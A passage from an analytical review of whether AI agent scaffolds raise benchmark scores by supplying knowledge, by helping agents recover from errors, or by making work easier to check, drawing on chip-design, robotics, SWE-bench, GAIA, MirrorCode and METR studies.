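If A to D are the scores, feedback adds B − A points without the fact and D − C with it. The share of the gain from feedback that disappears when the agent already has the fact is

1 − (D − C) / (B − A).

A result near 100% would mean that feedback had helped mainly by supplying the fact, while one near zero would mean that the agent needed feedback for other reasons, such as catching slips.

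The formula can mislead if the fact raises the score a lot, because feedback then has fewer failures left to fix. If feedback always fixes half of the failures, it adds 40 points to a score of 20% but only 20 points to a score of 60%. Researchers should also compare the share of failures that feedback fixes.

Liu, Hou and colleagues came closest to running this test. Before the evaluation, an agent experimented with the chip-design functions and added what it learned to their documentation. The researchers then tested agents on 158 tasks with and without these notes, and with and without the ability to run code.

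*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows a rougher comparison. Claude Opus 5 wrote programs for five simulated robot tasks and revised them using reports of what had happened. In some experiments, it also had scripts that human experts had written for those tasks.

| Study | Knowledge given in advance | Without feedback | With feedback | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
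|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | No notes | 32.3% | 75.3% | 43.0 | 64% |
| Chip design | Notes on undocumented behavior | 37.3% | 78.5% | 41.2 | 66% |
| Robotics | No expert scripts | 3% | 52% | 49 | 51% |
| Robotics | Expert scripts | 45% | 74% | 29 | 53% |

In chip design, the notes reduced the gain from feedback by only 4%. In robotics, the scripts reduced it by 41%, but feedback removed about half of the failures with or without them. Neither result suggests that feedback works mainly by supplying the facts the researchers gave in advance.

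Both comparisons have weaknesses. The chip-design notes were incomplete, and 12 of the full system's 34 failures still came from misusing functions, often because of undocumented requirements. Error messages may therefore have supplied facts that the notes lacked. The agents could also start over up to twice, and the full system scored 62.7% without these restarts, so part of the gain came from extra attempts. In robotics, the agent could revise its program up to five times without the expert scripts, but its score with them was measured after two revisions. The scripts contain working code as well as facts.

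No published experiment appears to have given agents exactly the facts that their error messages would have revealed. Researchers could do this by running the agents with feedback first, recording each new fact as I-PTC does, and then running all four versions on different tasks that use the same functions. The facts should also appear in the same form as in the feedback, because presentation matters. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave the robot agent the same position information in two forms, its success rate was 30% with positions relative to the room and 40% with positions relative to the objects.

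### Where "rather than by adding knowledge" holds

The claim that scaffolds work by error recovery "rather than by adding knowledge" is most plausible for programming with popular tools, where public skills added almost nothing. But this doesn't establish that recovery explains the gains, because banning strong commercial agents from running code on SWE-bench also lowered their scores by only about one point.

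Even in bug fixing, the claim fails for facts about the particular project. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave SWE-agent correct information before it started and still let it run tests. Each of the five kinds of information raised the success rate, and the benchmark's own tests for the bug helped most. On two of the three benchmarks, the next most useful were the chain of function calls that led to the bug and details of the functions used in the reference fix. The call chain often came from an error message, but the agent received it before making any mistake, so it helped as knowledge rather than as a correction.

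The claim also fails for private rules, specialist methods and unfamiliar applications, where an agent may get no sign that it is missing anything.

For undocumented software, knowledge and feedback can depend on each other. In the chip-design study, the model alone solved 23.6% of tasks and the full system solved 78.5%. Removing the ability to run code lowered the full system's score by 41.2 points, or 75% of the gain, and removing documentation search lowered it by 44.3 points, or 81%. These shares add up to more than 100% because each component contributed much less without the other. The agent needed the documentation to find the right functions and needed to run its code to get them working.

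## Whether ease of checking predicts how much a scaffold adds

The chip-design agent gained a lot from running its code because the software usually gave some sign that a call had failed, whereas an agent writing a business plan gets no such sign. If scaffolds work mainly through error recovery, they should add more on tasks with high verifiability, where an agent can easily and reliably check whether its work is right before it submits.

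### What makes work easy to check

Verifiability has at least five parts: whether a check exists, what resources it requires, how accurate it is, how much a failed check helps identify the error, and whether the agent can undo its mistakes. The table rates five kinds of task on each part, using rough judgments rather than measurements.

| Task | Available check | Cost | Accuracy | What a failure explains | Can the agent undo mistakes? |
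|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | The project's tests and any the agent writes | Seconds to minutes | Good for old behavior, weaker for the new fix | Often the input and the expected value | Yes |
| Proof in a proof assistant | The proof checker | Usually seconds | Almost perfect, if the statement is the right one | The line that fails and what remains to prove | Yes |
| Web search question | Comparing an answer with each condition in the question | A few searches | Good if the conditions are specific | Which condition fails, but not the right answer | Yes |
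| Visual design | Looking at the rendered result | Seconds | Good for overlapping text, poor for taste | Where the fault is, but rarely the best remedy | Yes, until somebody publishes it |
| Business plan | Arithmetic now, the market later | Months and money, for the market | Poor, because luck also affects sales | Very little | The text, but not the money spent |

A single label such as "verifiable" doesn't capture these differences. A design takes as little effort to inspect as a proof does, but is much harder to judge. A search question may have an accurate check that doesn't help the agent decide where to look next.

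Checking an answer can be far easier or far harder than producing it. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives the example of BrowseComp, a set of search questions. Answering one may require visiting hundreds of websites, but a few searches can confirm a proposed answer. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

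Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is slow, but once somebody has written thorough test cases, checking any solution is quick. A scaffold that supplies good tests therefore makes the task itself easier to verify.

### How much gain to expect

The earlier condition for when checking pays also gives an expected gain. Let a be the accuracy of the agent's first attempt. As before, d is the detection rate, r the repair rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the chance that a false alarm leads the agent to spoil correct work. The expected gain is

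(1 − a)dr − afb.

The first term is the share of runs that succeed only because of checking, and the second is the share that fail because of it. Whether a check exists, how many resources it takes to run and how accurate it is mostly affect d and f. How informative a failure is, and whether the agent can undo it, mostly affect r.

Four invented cases show how little the quality of the check can predict by itself:

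| Case | a | d | r | f | b | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate check, but the first attempt is nearly always right | 95% | 95% | 80% | 1% | 20% | 3.6 |
| Fair check, with frequent errors that the agent can often repair | 30% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 20.7 |
| Perfect check, but errors are too hard to repair | 10% | 100% | 5% | 0% | – | 4.5 |
| Poor check | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 0.0 |

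The largest gain comes from a fairly mediocre check. Easy checking helps most where first attempts often fail but the model can still repair them.

These two conditions can conflict, because a model that usually fails a task may also struggle to repair its attempt. If the check is perfect and a repair succeeds as often as a first attempt (r = a), the gain is a(1 − a). This gain peaks at 25 percentage points when the model gets half of its first attempts right, and falls to 9 points when the model gets 10% or 90% right.

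The formula gives the gain from checking, which isn't the same as the gain from a scaffold. If an agent in the default set-up already detects a share d₀ of its errors and a better scaffold raises this to d₁, the scaffold adds only about

(1 − a)r(d₁ − d₀),

leaving false alarms aside. A compiler that runs in one second may add almost nothing, because an agent with a shell would have used it anyway. A scaffold could add more on a visual task if the agent seldom looks at its own page, which fits the gains from critics that had to open and click through the result. So the easiest tasks to check aren't necessarily those where a scaffold adds most.

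### High scores are not large gains

AI companies train models on tasks that a program can grade. A model may therefore do well on checkable tasks because of its training, even if its scaffold adds nothing there. In this invented example, the scores and the gains point in opposite directions:

| Tasks | Default scaffold | Scaffold with more checks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 80% | 84% | 4 |
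| Hard to check | 30% | 40% | 10 |

The default scores show that the model is better at checkable work, but they don't on their own show where the scaffold helps.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result tracks quality closely, and the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

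This list overlaps only partly with what an agent needs during a run. A score alone can be enough for training, but an agent repairing its code also needs to know what went wrong. Whether an agent can undo a mistake matters little in training, since the next attempt can start from a fresh copy of the environment. A company can also train a model with an answer key that the agent will never see in use.

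If Wei is right, training should keep raising a on the most checkable tasks. That would leave fewer errors to repair, so scaffolds that work by recovering from errors would add less on those tasks, unless people moved on to harder tasks of the same kind.

### Software projects with thorough checks

Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) separates the effect of training from the effect of checking during a run. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas, he estimated that the best public models in March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years. He estimated that this was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, though he had earlier expected it to be about four times.

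He gives two reasons why easy checking helps. Companies can train models on tasks that are easy to check, and an agent can work productively on them for much longer. The agent writes tests or benchmarks, then improves its program against them. It can usually recover from a bad decision because a later test can expose it. This second reason closely resembles the idea that scaffolds work by helping agents recover from errors.

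But Greenblatt attributes the gap mainly to differences between the tasks rather than better scaffolding, and thinks that real limits of ability hold models back on METR's suite. He also ran agents on two large software projects and judged that they had done 3 to 12 months of useful human work. When he changed the prompts and scaffold settings, the results were "surprisingly invariant". His scaffold did have to compensate for agents that stopped before finishing, which is a matter of persistence as much as error detection.

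On a third project, to improve something in AI research that was already well optimized, the agent made a few days' to slightly over a week's progress. It had trouble finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. These are Greenblatt's own judgments of a handful of projects, so they can't support precise comparisons.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post offers a different explanation, which is that these tasks are easy to divide. If a program comes with tests, someone who knows little about the project could help reimplement it by picking one failing test, looking up the intended behavior, fixing the code and using the other tests to avoid breaking anything. A large team could finish the program this way, even if nobody worked on it for more than a few days. Greenblatt broadly agreed and described his own scaffold as mostly dividing up tasks.

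If the commenter is right, part of what looks like recovery from errors is organization of the work. A fresh instance of the model can use a failing test to see what to do next, whether or not an earlier instance made a mistake.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is a benchmark of this kind of work. The agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, and the new version must match the original's output on hundreds or thousands of tests. METR funded the project and helped develop it. Rein (2026) announced the first results on METR's behalf in *MirrorCode*, presenting them as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

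MirrorCode gives agents unusually good ways to check their work. According to Epoch AI, an agent can run the original program on any input and compare the output with that of its own program. It also gets documentation, example tests and a tool it can use any number of times to score its code on the visible tests. The benchmark hides 34% of the tests on average, so an agent can't pass by memorizing outputs. The agent works in an isolated environment, where mistakes are easy to undo.

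Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking they didn't solve the task.

Agents sometimes failed even with excellent checks. Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% when The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* covered it, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Newer models may do better, but the result resembles the third case in the table of invented gains. An agent that can query the original program has plenty of evidence of its errors, so it must have failed for some other reason, such as being unable to repair them or running out of budget.

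METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite either because the tasks come with a precise, checkable specification or because AI companies already train on similar tasks. The scores can't separate these explanations, and they can't be used to measure how much a scaffold adds, because Epoch AI runs every model in the same simple ReAct loop. Many of the original programs were probably also in the models' training data. Epoch AI doesn't think recall explains most of the results, since models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of recalling and failed on some they could recall.

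In comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* (2026), a critique of METR's measurements, a METR employee described MirrorCode as less representative of METR's existing tasks and said that models had partly saturated it during development. According to the comments, METR had also tried Claude Code and Codex on its main suite and found no significant improvement over its own scaffolds. The more elaborate scaffolds therefore added little or nothing on these checkable tasks. However, the comparison doesn't measure the value of checking, because METR's scaffolds already let agents run code.

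### Open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that most attempts to measure progress towards automated AI research use tasks whose results are easy to verify. Their CRUX project tests agents on long, messy tasks instead.

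In an early CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote two machine-learning papers on the topics of two existing papers. The researchers who wrote the existing papers reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticized poorly motivated experiments, a lack of new ideas and impenetrable writing. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

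Code for a badly chosen experiment can run perfectly, so execution feedback wouldn't have caught these faults. The reviewers did catch them, but this required an expert to read the whole paper. A critic in the scaffold might check for them with less effort, but it would need good judgment about research, which the agents lacked.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update to METR's capability tests. The update likewise includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

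These comparisons are evidence that models perform worse on open-ended work, but they don't show that scaffolds add less there, because none of them changed the scaffold. Adding written skills to a scaffold raised scores more in natural science than in software.

Whether a task is verifiable also depends partly on the model. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an experiment on AI debate. In the experiment, two players argue about which digit an image shows by revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six pixels. The researcher wrote 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

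Almost no attempt before GPT-5 reproduced the experiment, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. Early attempts were so poor that checking them against these requirements would not have shown which were better, and the task would have looked unsuitable for automatic grading. Later, the same requirements could be used to tell better attempts from worse ones.

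One of the later errors was a missing minus sign, which made the lying player cooperate with its opponent. A program with this error can run normally, so an agent would need something like the researcher's list to find it.

### A null result on METR's tasks

In 2026, a researcher used METR's data to test directly whether checkable tasks are easier for AI. The study covered tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, the two sets that supply METR's longer tasks. GPT-5.4 was placed in each task's environment with the same tools as an agent and rated the task on about 25 factors. Several of these factors are aspects of verifiability: whether an agent could check its score with little effort, whether it would get informative error messages, and whether it could always recover from a mistake.

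METR's time-horizon curves predict how often a model will succeed on a task from how long the task takes people. The researcher compared four models' actual success rates with these predictions, then looked for factors that explained the differences.

The researcher had named three factors in advance as the most promising. One combined how easy a task is to check with how little it requires new ideas. All three had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Only one factor in the wider set had a significant effect in the expected direction, and only on one of three statistical measures. That factor was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, which concerns knowledge more than checking.

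The researcher still believes that models are much stronger on some kinds of task than others. The narrow choice of tasks is a plausible reason for the null result. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on METR's method, notes that the benchmark contains only precisely specified tasks that a program can check. Because these tasks differ so little in verifiability, any effect it has would be hard to detect.

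A standard formula for restricted samples shows how strong this effect can be. Let ρ be the correlation between checkability and success across all kinds of work, and u the spread of checkability in the sample as a fraction of its spread across all work. The expected correlation within the sample is

ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

If ρ is 0.6 and METR's tasks cover a quarter of the full spread, the correlation within the sample is 0.18. With 150 tasks, that would be barely distinguishable from zero, and it would not be distinguishable after correcting for tests of 25 factors.

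An earlier result suggests that related features matter. Kwa and colleagues scored HCAST tasks for "messiness", the degree to which they had the complications of real work. A comment on *The length of horizons* quotes their finding that agents did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, with an R² of 0.25. But no task scored above 8 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

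The curves that the null result relies on may also be inaccurate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose almost linearly. A curve that assumes a steady rise will therefore misestimate the difficulty of tasks of some lengths, which adds noise to any search for other causes.

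Even a perfect version of this study could not test whether scaffolds add more where checking is easy, because it measured how well four models did on each task, not how much their scores changed when the scaffold changed. The null result therefore doesn't count against the idea, and a positive result would not have confirmed it.

### Gains on different benchmarks

Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On most of its benchmarks, each model runs under both a generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, and a specialist scaffold adapted to the benchmark. Comparing a model's results under the two shows how much the specialist scaffold adds for that model.

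On ScienceAgentBench, where agents write programs to analyze scientific data, the specialist scaffold, Self-Debug, runs the model's program and returns any error message so that the model can revise it. Switching to Self-Debug consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA's research questions, switching to the Open Deep Research scaffold helped some models and harmed others.

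This contrast fits the prediction, since a program gives error messages, unlike a research question. But the generalist agent also runs Python and sees its errors, so Self-Debug didn't introduce that feedback. More checking would normally make runs longer and more expensive, yet Self-Debug cost less, so it may have helped by keeping the agent to a short, simple loop.

The published averages appear only in charts, so the table gives directions and not sizes:

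| Benchmark | Checks available to the agent | Effect of changing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Running the program reveals crashes, but not a wrong analysis | Consistently more accurate and cheaper |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | Running the published code shows whether it works | Clear differences; Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code |
| SciCode (scientific programming problems) | Running the code; the official tests stay hidden | Irregular differences |
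| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Running the project's existing tests | SWE-agent lowered some models' performance |
| GAIA | Searching again or repeating a calculation | Some models gained and others lost |

The rows in the table don't follow the predicted order. Existing project tests are arguably the best checks in the table, yet a specialist scaffold made some models perform worse on SWE-bench. The results for critics don't follow a simple order either, since critics improved both programming and visual work.

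A closer fit in the table would still prove little, because with only five benchmarks the gains would have to match the predicted order almost perfectly before chance became an unlikely explanation. If ease of checking had no bearing on the gains, they would match the predicted order, or have only one pair out of order, about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). Allowing up to two pairs out of order raises that to about 12%.

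The larger problem is that the scaffold changes along with the task, which more benchmarks wouldn't solve. Self-Debug, SWE-agent and Open Deep Research differ in their tools, prompts and loops as well as in how they check work. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and that many of their own results depend on using the generalist scaffold as a baseline.

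The effect also depends heavily on the model. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% for random ordering. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best under one scaffold tended not to do best in Claude Code. Averages for a benchmark can therefore change with the choice of models, even if the available checks stay the same.

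### Changing the check but not the task

A better comparison keeps the task fixed and varies the check. Tao and colleagues did this for bug fixing. The worst tests lowered the repair agent's score, and the benchmark's own tests raised it most. So even within one kind of work, whether a scaffold helps or harms can depend on how accurate the check is.

MirrorCode would suit a broader experiment because researchers could remove its checks one at a time. They could run the same model under a simple scaffold and a richer one, first with the original program and the scoring tool available, then with only the documentation and example outputs. If the richer scaffold raises the score by G₁ points with the checks and G₀ without them, G₁ − G₀ measures how much easy checking increases the scaffold's contribution. Training on similar tasks can't by itself explain the difference, since all four conditions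 use the same model and programs.

The comparison would need many runs. Even with 90 runs of each version, the number MirrorCode's leaderboard uses for each model, the standard error of G₁ − G₀ could be about 10 points if the runs are independent and about half succeed. Using smaller programs would make more runs practical. Researchers would also have to grade the agent's first complete attempts, for two reasons. Removing the checks could make the agent more careful, and if accuracy on those attempts were near 0% or 100%, either scaffold would have little room to help.

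## Whether scaffolds still help models that check their own work

AI companies increasingly train models to test and repair their own work. A scaffold may then add less, because the model already does what the scaffold used to make it do.

### How training moves checking into the model

In reinforcement learning for coding, a model attempts each task many times, and hidden tests determine whether each attempt passes. Training then makes the model's choices in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. If checking its work helps the model pass, training can reinforce that habit without a separate reward for it.

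Suppose a model attempts a task 32 times. In 16 attempts it tests and repairs its code, and 12 of those pass. In the other 16 it skips the checks, and 8 pass. The overall pass rate is 62.5%. A common training method scores each attempt by how far its result lies above or below this average. Attempts with checks average 12.5 points above it and attempts without them 12.5 points below, so training makes checking more common. If all 32 attempts pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

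*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, September 2026) trained the model MiMo-V2.5 this way on 5,545 tasks. The average number of different checking commands it used rose from 2.03 to 2.53, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. Runs in which the agent wrote its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often, though easier tasks may also leave more room for checking.

Training seems to change the habit of checking more than the ability to recover. In August 2026, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, reported how similar training changed Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

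| Behavior | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reread the files it had edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Solved the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |

The model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.8 to 9.4 points, depending on the scaffold, but its success rate after a failed command rose by only 2.9 points.

The habit also differs between models. Under Terminus 2, agents checked almost every finished solution, while GPT-5.2 rarely wrote new tests.

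Once a model checks its work unprompted, a scaffold may save money by making it check less. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (September 2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues gave four open models a written plan they could update as they worked. The plan kept weaker models going long enough to attempt an edit, which raised their scores. For stronger models, it mainly cut redundant checks after an edit, which lowered costs and hardly changed accuracy. Models that were good with the command line also worked well with only a shell, even though the shell-only setup lacked an automatic error check after each edit.

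Anthropic described a similar change in March 2026, in a scaffold for building whole applications. A critic clicked through each application like a user and reported faults. With Claude Opus 4.5, the critic caught important problems throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, many tasks no longer needed the critic, but it still helped on the hardest parts. In a music program, the critic found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. These conclusions rest on one engineer's reading of a few builds.

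### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR tested whether scaffolds built by the models' developers would lengthen the time horizons it had measured with simpler scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in the simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one instance of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

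METR estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the horizons from many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably ahead, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 had done better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each company's scaffold was compared with the METR scaffold that had worked better for that company's model.

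Some of the failures involved poor recovery from mistakes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway instead of going back. In another task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in a script that didn't print the results. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

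METR also looked for technical causes. It found that the scoring code had rejected some right answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores. Raising the token budget for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the horizon. METR thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model tuned for Codex, might do better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. The comparison therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit.

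### Similar scores at different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, compared three open-source scaffolds. They ran two models once on each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5, tasks solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
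|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold. With 50 tasks, even the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

The 40-fold figure is probably too high. Goose's count for Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 per turn. An agent normally resends the instructions and the growing record to the model every turn, which takes thousands of tokens, so Goose's count may leave out most of this repeated input. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds report tokens differently but consider the ratio robust.

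OpenHands-SDK has explicit verification steps, but they didn't prevent agents from accepting wrong answers. It was the only scaffold with failures that Vats and Golev attributed to accepting a plausible but wrong solution, and there were 14 such failures in 100 runs.

The best evidence on current models comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, October 2026). They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed 26%.

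Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of these tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, it solved 95.1% with Claude Code, 93.1% with mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% with OpenCode. Claude Code's lead of about 2 points wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Liu and Han also tested three other versions of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks: a release from a year earlier, one without editing tools, and one without a shell. Each scored within one task of the unmodified scaffold. An agent without a shell has no ordinary way to run tests, so the result for that version resembles the small effect of banning code execution. But 45 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points.

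The scaffold did matter for some models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on a larger set of 445 tasks, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. This ended 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but its scores in the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

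The difference in cost between scaffolds also varied by model. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Both differences are far smaller than the 40-fold difference in tokens that Vats and Golev reported.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

In June 2026, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a prediction registered before the data came in: that scaffolds would make less difference to stronger models. Five models each attempted 139 GAIA questions three times under three scaffolds, with their extended reasoning switched off:

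- ReAct is the simple loop, with no separate planner or reviewer.
- Planner-actor-rater has one instance plan, another act and a third accept the answer or send it back.
- Planner-then-executor writes a plan and gives it to a fresh instance to carry out. Nobody reviews the answer.

The table gives accuracy on the harder of the two levels tested, leaving out runs that ended because of an error in Anthropic's interface:

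| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest spread between scaffolds, at 28 points, and Starace rejected the prediction. However, ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and the difference between them was 26 points for Haiku, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, so it shrank as Claude models got stronger. It was still 11 points for Gemini.

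Leaving out the interrupted runs may also exaggerate Opus's spread. The error that interrupted them tended to occur after the scaffold had dropped old web addresses from the record, which suggests that they were long runs on hard questions. If they are counted as failures, the spread falls to 14 points.

Starace measured recovery as the share of runs with a tool error that still ended in a correct answer. On the harder level, the averages across models were 38% for ReAct, 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. The 57% depends heavily on Haiku, which had only one run with an error and recovered from it. Opus recovered in 29% of such runs with ReAct, 29% with planner-actor-rater and 59% with planner-then-executor. GPT-5.5 recovered in 65%, 66% and 75%, in the same order. For these two models, adding a rater made almost no difference to recovery compared with ReAct.

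Recovery from tool errors also can't explain Opus's higher score with planner-actor-rater. Opus gave 180 right answers in 258 attempts with that scaffold and 144 in 258 with ReAct, but only 5 of the 180 and 6 of the 144 followed a tool error. The rater could have caught wrong answers that involved no tool error, but Opus did almost as well with planner-then-executor, which has no rater.

### The jump on CORE-Bench

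In December 2025, changing the scaffold nearly doubled a strong model's score on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), from the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code.

Corrected grading then raised the Claude Code score from 78% to 95%. The team found that eight answers marked wrong were right, and removed one task because its data was no longer online. The scaffold accounts for only the 36-point difference between CORE-Agent's 42% and Claude Code's 78%. The team gave no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so its 42% isn't comparable with Claude Code's 95%.

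Among the other models, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%, but lowered Opus 4.1 by almost 10 points. The team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, which is consistent with CORE-Agent holding it back. Both scaffolds let the agent run code, so access to error messages can't explain the jump.

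The same model can still score very differently in different scaffolds. *ANCHOR* (October 2026), a benchmark of coding under constraints, reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline. The difference was 2.9 points for GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline. *How good is your harness?*, presented at ICML 2026, found that choosing the best scaffold improved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 about as much as choosing the best model. The gain from choosing the best scaffold depends partly on how bad the worst ones are.

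### Why many comparisons find so little

Small samples explain some of the null results. If changing the scaffold changes the outcome on a share φ of n tasks, a study with one run per task has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly

2.8√(φ/n).

With Liu and Han's φ of 13%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 100 tasks, a 5-point difference about 400, and a 2-point difference about 2,500. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, so they could have missed a useful improvement. But sample size can't explain everything, because Liu and Han's larger set was big enough to rule out differences of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

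Strong models seem to have made some parts of scaffolds redundant, such as special editing tools for bug fixing and critics on tasks that the model already does reliably. But scaffolds as a whole still matter. Critics improved the average scores of the 2026 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and a badly matched scaffold can lower a strong model's score by dozens of points.

The similarity of the scaffolds is probably a bigger reason for the small difference between their results. Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and ReAct all let the model act, read the result and act again, so a model that has learned to test and repair its work can do so in any of them. Replacing one with another leaves this loop largely intact, so the small difference doesn't show that the loop contributes little.

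### How much scaffold work is enough

An evaluator can find a serious mismatch between a model and its scaffold in a few runs, but needs far more to show that a small refinement helps. A sensible start is a simple loop that gives the model a shell and a generous budget. The evaluator can then try the model developer's own scaffold on about 100 tasks and run the simple loop again to see how much the score varies by chance. Reading the runs where the scaffolds' results differ most can expose faults such as cut-off responses or a scorer that rejects answers with extra spaces.

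If no large difference appears, further general tuning probably won't change the conclusion much. *Harness Engineering* (September 2026), a study of eleven scaffolds' code, proposes looking for a "minimum viable scaffold", the simplest one that reaches a chosen success rate with a given model and set of tasks. It predicts diminishing returns from added complexity but doesn't measure them.

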